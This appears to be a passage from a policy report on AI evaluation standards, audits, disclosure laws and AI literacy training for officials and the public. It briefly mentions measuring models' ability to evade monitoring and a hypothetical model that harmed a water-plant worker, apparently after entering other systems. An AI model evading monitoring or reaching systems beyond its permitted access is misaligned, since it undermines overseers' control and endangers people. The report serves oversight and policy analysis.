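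Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Both companies are proposing rules for themselves and their rivals, so neither is a neutral judge of which measure is best. Perplexity seems worth reporting to auditors alongside these measures, but too narrow to serve as the only limit. A company would also have less reason to manipulate a figure it only had to report than one used as a limit.

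Kaplan also said in the reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the state laws' threshold of 10^26, and many took far fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, the threshold misses most of a leading company's new models, so the laws required no transparency reports for them and any system cards Anthropic published for them were voluntary.

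### What public bodies supply

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, does most of the public work on AI measurement in the United States. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and writes voluntary guidance on how to test them. A January 2026 draft of this guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

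The UK's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test. The institute's researchers have also released statistical tools for analyzing results from related questions. In November 2024, the UK, the United States, the European Union and seven other countries formed an international network of such institutes. The network's members run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. In late 2025, the network adopted a new name that lists measurement first.

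*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, notes that governments have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that private testers lack. But the people who hold these assets would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. Developers also still have most of the technical talent and access to the models.

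OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI test models before release but would let a company release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect if CAISI were short of staff. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

### Whether standards have to come before mandates

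Khan makes a strong case for building measurement methods before relying on mandates. Officials can enforce a duty only if someone can tell whether a company has met it. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, or the risk that people will lose control of a model. A law requiring companies to evaluate these risks would not bind them until a method existed. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it would be measuring.

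Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Khan worries most that Congress could cancel the state laws immediately and replace them with federal duties that nobody could yet carry out.

People who want mandates first can reply that standards need data and only a mandate will produce enough of it. A standards body can't learn which tests predict harm if companies choose their own tests, publish their best results and change the format each year. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide a way to learn from real outcomes and update standards. If companies' duties began only when the standards were ready, those that benefit from weak measurement would also have little reason to help improve it.

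Financial audits also became compulsory before accountants had agreed on how to do them. In 1933 and 1934, Congress required them for companies that sold shares to the public. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported roughly $20 million of inventory and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditors had not checked the warehouses, because accepted practice did not require it. Accountants published their first official auditing procedures the following year, and in 1948 they adopted "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase used in the Illinois act.

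Accounting history supports the view that mandates can produce standards, though that lesson came from a large fraud. Investors could recover from bad early audits, whereas the state AI laws concern accidents that could kill dozens of people. Officials should therefore learn from the first AI audits but should not treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe to release.

The two sides disagree less about disclosure. Khan thinks Congress could introduce transparency reports sooner than any other part of OpenAI's proposal, because companies' published frameworks, SB 53 and the European code already provide templates. She would specify what the reports contain, when and where companies file them, and who rules on disputed redactions. A regulator would receive the full text.

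A legislature could also require developers to report every run of a test, the number of trials, the range of uncertainty and the time testers had. Developers can collect these facts before anyone agrees on what counts as dangerous. A rule that barred models scoring above a certain level would need much better evidence that the score predicted harm.

Shared tests would make companies' reports easier to compare, but developers could train their models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect their criteria from this kind of gaming. The simplest compromise is to give every company the same small set of public tests and let each auditor add private ones. If a model did much better on the public tests than on private ones of similar difficulty, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained it to pass the public ones.

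## AI literacy for officials, users and the public

Better measurement helps only people who know what to ask about a score. An official who reads that a model scored 54 percent on a test should ask how many questions it had. A hospital manager should notice if the test covered a different version of the product. AI literacy programmes could teach this, but most teach people to use AI at work or school, and very few cover developers' claims about their own models.

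### What the term means

One of the most cited academic definitions, from Duri Long and Brian Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), describes AI literacy as competencies that let people critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool in daily life. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act covers the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote a third definition for schools. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*, literate pupils understand how AI systems work, critically evaluate their outputs and use them ethically, responsibly and creatively.

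All three definitions include critical judgement, but mainly of AI outputs or of AI in general. Kivinen (2025) quotes a typical competence from a draft of the school framework: "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised, or rejected." A pupil who learns this may catch an invented reference in an essay. To judge a safety framework or an audit, people need other knowledge, such as how a company can choose a test that makes its system look good and who paid the auditor.

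An experiment with GPT-4, now an old model, suggests that people can get better at using an AI tool without learning when to doubt it. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of those who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60 percent of those who used it after a short training in how to write prompts.

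People can trust AI, meaning they are willing to rely on it, without understanding it. A good literacy programme would raise trust in reliable systems and lower it in unreliable ones, so its organisers can't judge it by whether people trust AI more afterwards.

### What different readers need to be able to do

Legislators have to write duties that somebody can check, and regulators have to notice what a company left out. When Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, sends New York a short statement about the water plant, the official who reads it should notice that Larkfield hasn't mentioned whether the model entered other systems. Officials need a fair idea of what an evaluator could have found with more time and access, though they don't need to be able to run an evaluation themselves.

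An organisation that buys AI needs to work out whether a disclosure applies to its own use. A hospital that plans to connect Larkfield's model to patient records through its own software can learn little from an audit of Larkfield's standard chatbot. A large buyer can also ask for things a citizen can't, such as advance notice of model changes or confidential access to the full audit report.

The buyer's staff then have to work with the system. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes three levels of training for them. Everybody would learn what AI is and which systems the organisation uses. People who use a system in their jobs would also learn how it fails and how to check its output. Those who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that scores credit applications, would have to recognise malfunctions and bias and know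 when to override the system. Their employer would assess and document their competence. The scheme is sensible, but all three levels concern systems that staff operate or oversee. A purchasing officer would need further training to question a developer's evidence.

Citizens need to know less. It would help if they could tell an auditor's finding from a company's own claim and understood that "independently audited" doesn't mean "safe". Nobody should expect them to read system cards, which often run to more than a hundred pages.

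### Reading a redacted audit summary

Suppose Larkfield has its first Illinois audit in 2028. The auditor writes in the public summary that Larkfield "substantially complied" with its obligations and had two deviations, one of them material. Larkfield has removed the details "for public safety".

A hurried reader would take this as a pass. A trained official would ask:

- Which obligations did the auditor examine, and did anybody assess whether the models were safe?
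- How did the auditor decide what counted as substantial?
- What was the material deviation, which model did it affect, and has Larkfield fixed the problem?
- Did the audit cover models that only Larkfield's staff use?
- Did the auditor rerun any tests and interview staff, or only read documents?
- What did the auditor ask for and not get?
- Does the auditor agree that the redactions were necessary?
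- Who chose the auditor, and what else does the auditor's firm sell to Larkfield?
- Which models has Larkfield released or changed since the audit?

The full report should answer some of these, but Larkfield can redact parts of it.

Suppose the official calls Larkfield, learns that the company completed 46 of the 48 steps its framework required, or 96 percent, and asks about the other two. Larkfield had skipped an outside test of biological risk for the most capable model it sold, and had released that model before the head of safety approved it. The auditor had treated the missing approval as a paperwork error. The 96 percent figure is accurate, but it gives every step the same weight, and Larkfield missed the two checks most likely to stop a dangerous release.

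An official could ask all this without knowing how to code, but Larkfield may not have to answer. Illinois officials may receive only the redacted copy, so a well-trained official without a subpoena could ask excellent questions and get no answers.

### Europe's weakened training duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that develop or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act did not define "sufficient", and the Commission chose not to either. National market surveillance authorities oversee compliance, according to data.europa.eu.

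In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from companies and telling governments to encourage training instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer duty and largely succeeded, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026. According to its preamble, strict duties did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

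An employer could now probably comply by offering staff a short online course and keeping a record of it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require more, including that trained people oversee the systems. But the same amendment postponed those rules until December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Even the original Article 4 might not have achieved much. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any public or private literacy programme does what the article required. Companies mostly train staff to be productive, while the law is about whether staff understand how systems fail. Nobody accredits the courses, so a provider can sell one that looks compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. Velasco and colleagues oppose certificates for now because there is no validated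 way to measure what people have learned.

### Programmes for schools, workers and civil servants

| Programme | Main content | Reach or budget |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and European Commission school framework (June 2026) | 19 competences for engaging with, creating with, managing and shaping AI | Voluntary guidance for primary and secondary schools |
| US executive order on AI education (April 2025) | AI lessons in schools, teacher training, apprenticeships | No new money; agencies are to use existing grants |
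| US Labor Department framework (February 2026) | How AI works, its uses, directing it, evaluating its outputs, using it responsibly | Voluntary guidance for training providers |
| UK training partnerships with Google, Microsoft and IBM | Short courses for the workplace, with a digital badge | Target of 10 million workers by 2030 |
| Finland's Elements of AI (2018) | Basic concepts | Free; over a million learners worldwide |
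| China's school programme (2025) | AI lessons at primary and secondary level | About 1.8 million pupils in Beijing alone |

The European school framework goes furthest towards critical judgement. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that over 2,000 people from more than 100 countries commented on the draft. Pupils learn how to use AI and how to decide when not to. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, 68 percent of teenagers already use AI. In 2029, PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time (KI-Campus, *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission*, 2026). The results should show which countries' pupils can judge what they see online, but they will come too late to guide any of the laws now taking effect.

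The American programmes are mainly about jobs. The executive order created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and more than 60 companies and other organisations pledged to help schools with money, technology or training. The Labor Department's framework includes evaluating outputs, but neither it nor the executive order covers how to read a developer's safety claims.

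Civil servants are mostly trained to use AI in their own work, which was the chief aim of the training Britain announced in 2025 for more than 400,000 of them. The US AI Training Act of 2022 comes closer to what disclosure laws need, since it requires the government to teach officials who buy technology how AI works, what risks it carries and how to recognise trustworthy systems. Stanford University runs a three-day "boot camp" for congressional staff. In that time they can learn what a benchmark is, but probably not how to critically evaluate a company's argument that its model is safe.

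### How researchers measure AI literacy

Most AI literacy questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, for example by asking how strongly they agree that they can judge the strengths and limits of an AI product. Tomáš Lintner's *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and three tested what people knew. Researchers had designed them for the general public, students and teachers, so a government that wanted to know whether its officials could question an audit would have to build its own test. Nobody had checked whether any of the scales worked equally well across cultures.

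Self-ratings are a poor guide to performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance exam. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the study can't show whether knowing about AI makes people overconfident or whether overconfident people claim to know more.

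Tests with right answers measure AI literacy better than self-ratings do. Jin and colleagues developed GLAT, a 20-question multiple-choice test, with 355 university students. Its scores were better than students' self-ratings at predicting how well they worked with a chatbot. A similar test for officials could give them Larkfield's audit summary and count how many important questions they ask.

### What training can change

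There are few good trials of AI literacy training, but more of training in related subjects. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. In the United States, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 percent, and some of the gain lasted several weeks. In India, they improved it by 17.5 percent among well-educated internet users, but the gain did not last, and the tips had no effect in a largely rural part of the country.

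Financial education has a longer record, and researchers disagree about how well it works. Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer pooled 201 studies in 2014 and found that it explained only 0.1 percent of the differences in people's financial behaviour, and that even long courses had little effect after about two years. But Kaiser and colleagues (2022) combined 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behaviour. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer suggested teaching people just before they need to use the knowledge, which would suit officials well. Illinois, for example, could train its staff in the months before the first audit reports arrive.

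### People who know less are keener on AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more willing to use AI, though one might expect the reverse. Their evidence came from a comparison of countries and six further studies.

People who knew less about AI tended to think it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. But they were also more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link weakened or reversed for tasks people don't see as distinctively human, such as analysing test results.

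Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that a course would make anyone less keen on AI. But it suggests that governments may struggle to increase both adoption and critical judgement through training. Tully and her co-authors point out that companies might benefit from aiming their products at people with lower AI literacy, and that explaining how AI works could reduce its appeal. A company that pays for literacy courses may therefore prefer to focus on how to use AI rather than how it works.

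### How people read labels and disclosures

Researchers have tested labels on AI-made content much more than they have tested safety documents. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Readers apparently assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely, without any human checking. They treated a label about a headline's origin as a sign of low quality, and they could similarly mistake "independently audited" for a sign of high quality.

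More information doesn't always help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who used a model's estimates to predict the prices of flats. Participants who could see how the model reached its estimates were worse at noticing its large errors, seemingly because they had too much to look at. A 200-page system card could easily have the same effect on a busy official.

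A standard format can help readers find information. Kelley and colleagues (2010) had 764 people look up facts in companies' privacy policies. With a standard table and some instruction in how to use it, people found the facts faster and more accurately than in ordinary policies. The state laws specify which topics a safety framework must cover but don't set a standard layout. If every company had to put the same ten facts on the first page, readers might gain more than they would from a course.

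### Do experts and the public disagree because the public knows less?

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but differed widely on what they expected it to do in the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

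The groups agree about the present, which suggests that their other disagreements don't arise simply from public ignorance about AI. But staff have relevant experience that others lack. Of those who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. Staff may also see models that the company hasn't released. A literacy course could not give the public that knowledge, though better disclosure might.

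There are other explanations for the gap between the staff's expectations and the public's. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees will gain financially if they are right. Nobody can check the 2030 forecasts yet, so the survey can't show that the public should move its expectations closer to the staff's.

The method also makes the public look more certain than it is. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, notes that 12 to 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not choose "don't know". If the Nobel question fell within that range, only about 31 to 34 percent of all adults surveyed said yes to 2030. The published figure rose from 39 to 44 percent when the pollsters asked a new sample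 in September, which suggests that opinions are still fairly unsettled.

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups seem to share a rough theory of the economy but to disagree about how good AI will get.

The Pew Research Center also found wide gaps, in surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts that Wiblin discusses with Pew researcher Eileen Yam. Some of these gaps concern what people value. Anthropic (2026) found in an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that 64 percent feared job losses from AI and 56 percent feared becoming mentally dependent on it. A person can fully understand the technology and still fear both, so officials who treat such fears as a lack of education will misread voters.

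### Whether literacy makes disclosure and audits work better

The best evidence that skill matters comes from cases where people with different skills examined the same thing. The state comptroller's auditors found many more possible breaches of New York City's hiring-audit law than the city's department had found at the same companies. METR found a counting error in Anthropic's staff survey that others had missed. Skill may not be the only reason for these findings, since the auditors and METR may also have spent more time or had better access.

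How much training helps depends on how many people read a document. Suppose an untrained reader has a 30 percent chance of noticing that a company left out an important test, and training raises this to 50 percent. If ten people read a public framework independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, without training and 99.9 percent with it. If a single official reads a confidential report, training raises the chance from 30 to 50 percent. The ten readers may share a blind spot, which would lower their combined chance, but the calculation still suggests that governments should first train the few officials who read incident reports and internal-use summaries, since nobody else will catch what they miss.

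AI literacy can't make up for missing information or powers. The Midas Project asked careful questions but could not make Google produce its missing evaluations, and a better-educated public could not have learned about the Medicare breach any sooner. Training makes good disclosure rules more useful and can help officials see where the rules are weak, but governments still have to make companies write informative safety reports.

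### Who should carry the burden

Critics of literacy programmes worry that they move responsibility from companies to individuals. *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008), by the law professor Lauren Willis, argues that faith in education gives lawmakers an excuse not to regulate, and that consumers then get blamed when they choose badly in a market that even experts find confusing. The argument is stronger for catastrophic risk from AI, because a borrower can turn down a loan, but no amount of literacy would have protected the worker at the water plant from Larkfield's model.

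Schools are also a slow way to build public AI literacy. A ten-year-old who begins AI lessons in 2026 won't be able to vote until 2034, six years after the first Illinois audits are due. Much of what pupils learn about particular products will be out of date by then, though the habit of asking who ran a test and who paid for it should last longer.

Technology companies have a good deal of influence over what people learn about AI. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million for an academy, run with the American Federation of Teachers, that aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. CodeAI, the nonprofit formerly called Code.org, supported the OECD framework and has received large donations from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This funding doesn't prove that the lessons are biased, and the companies know their products well. But they have little reason to pay for a lesson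 on how a risk report can mislead its readers, so public bodies or universities should write it.

Defenders can answer much of this by changing who gets the training. The people who need it most are the journalists, legislators' aides, purchasing officers and government lawyers who read safety documents on other people's behalf, and there are few enough of them to train properly. The teachers' academy will spend $23 million, or about $57.50 per teacher. The same money would pay for a $5,000 course for 4,600 officials and journalists, which is probably more than will ever read an AI audit.

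Congress once had readers of this kind at the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 explained technical subjects to members of both parties until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some of this work through a science and technology team it set up in 2019. If that team had enough AI specialists and a legal right to see unredacted audit reports, it could explain what "substantially complied" might leave out, so that 535 legislators would not each have to learn this themselves.
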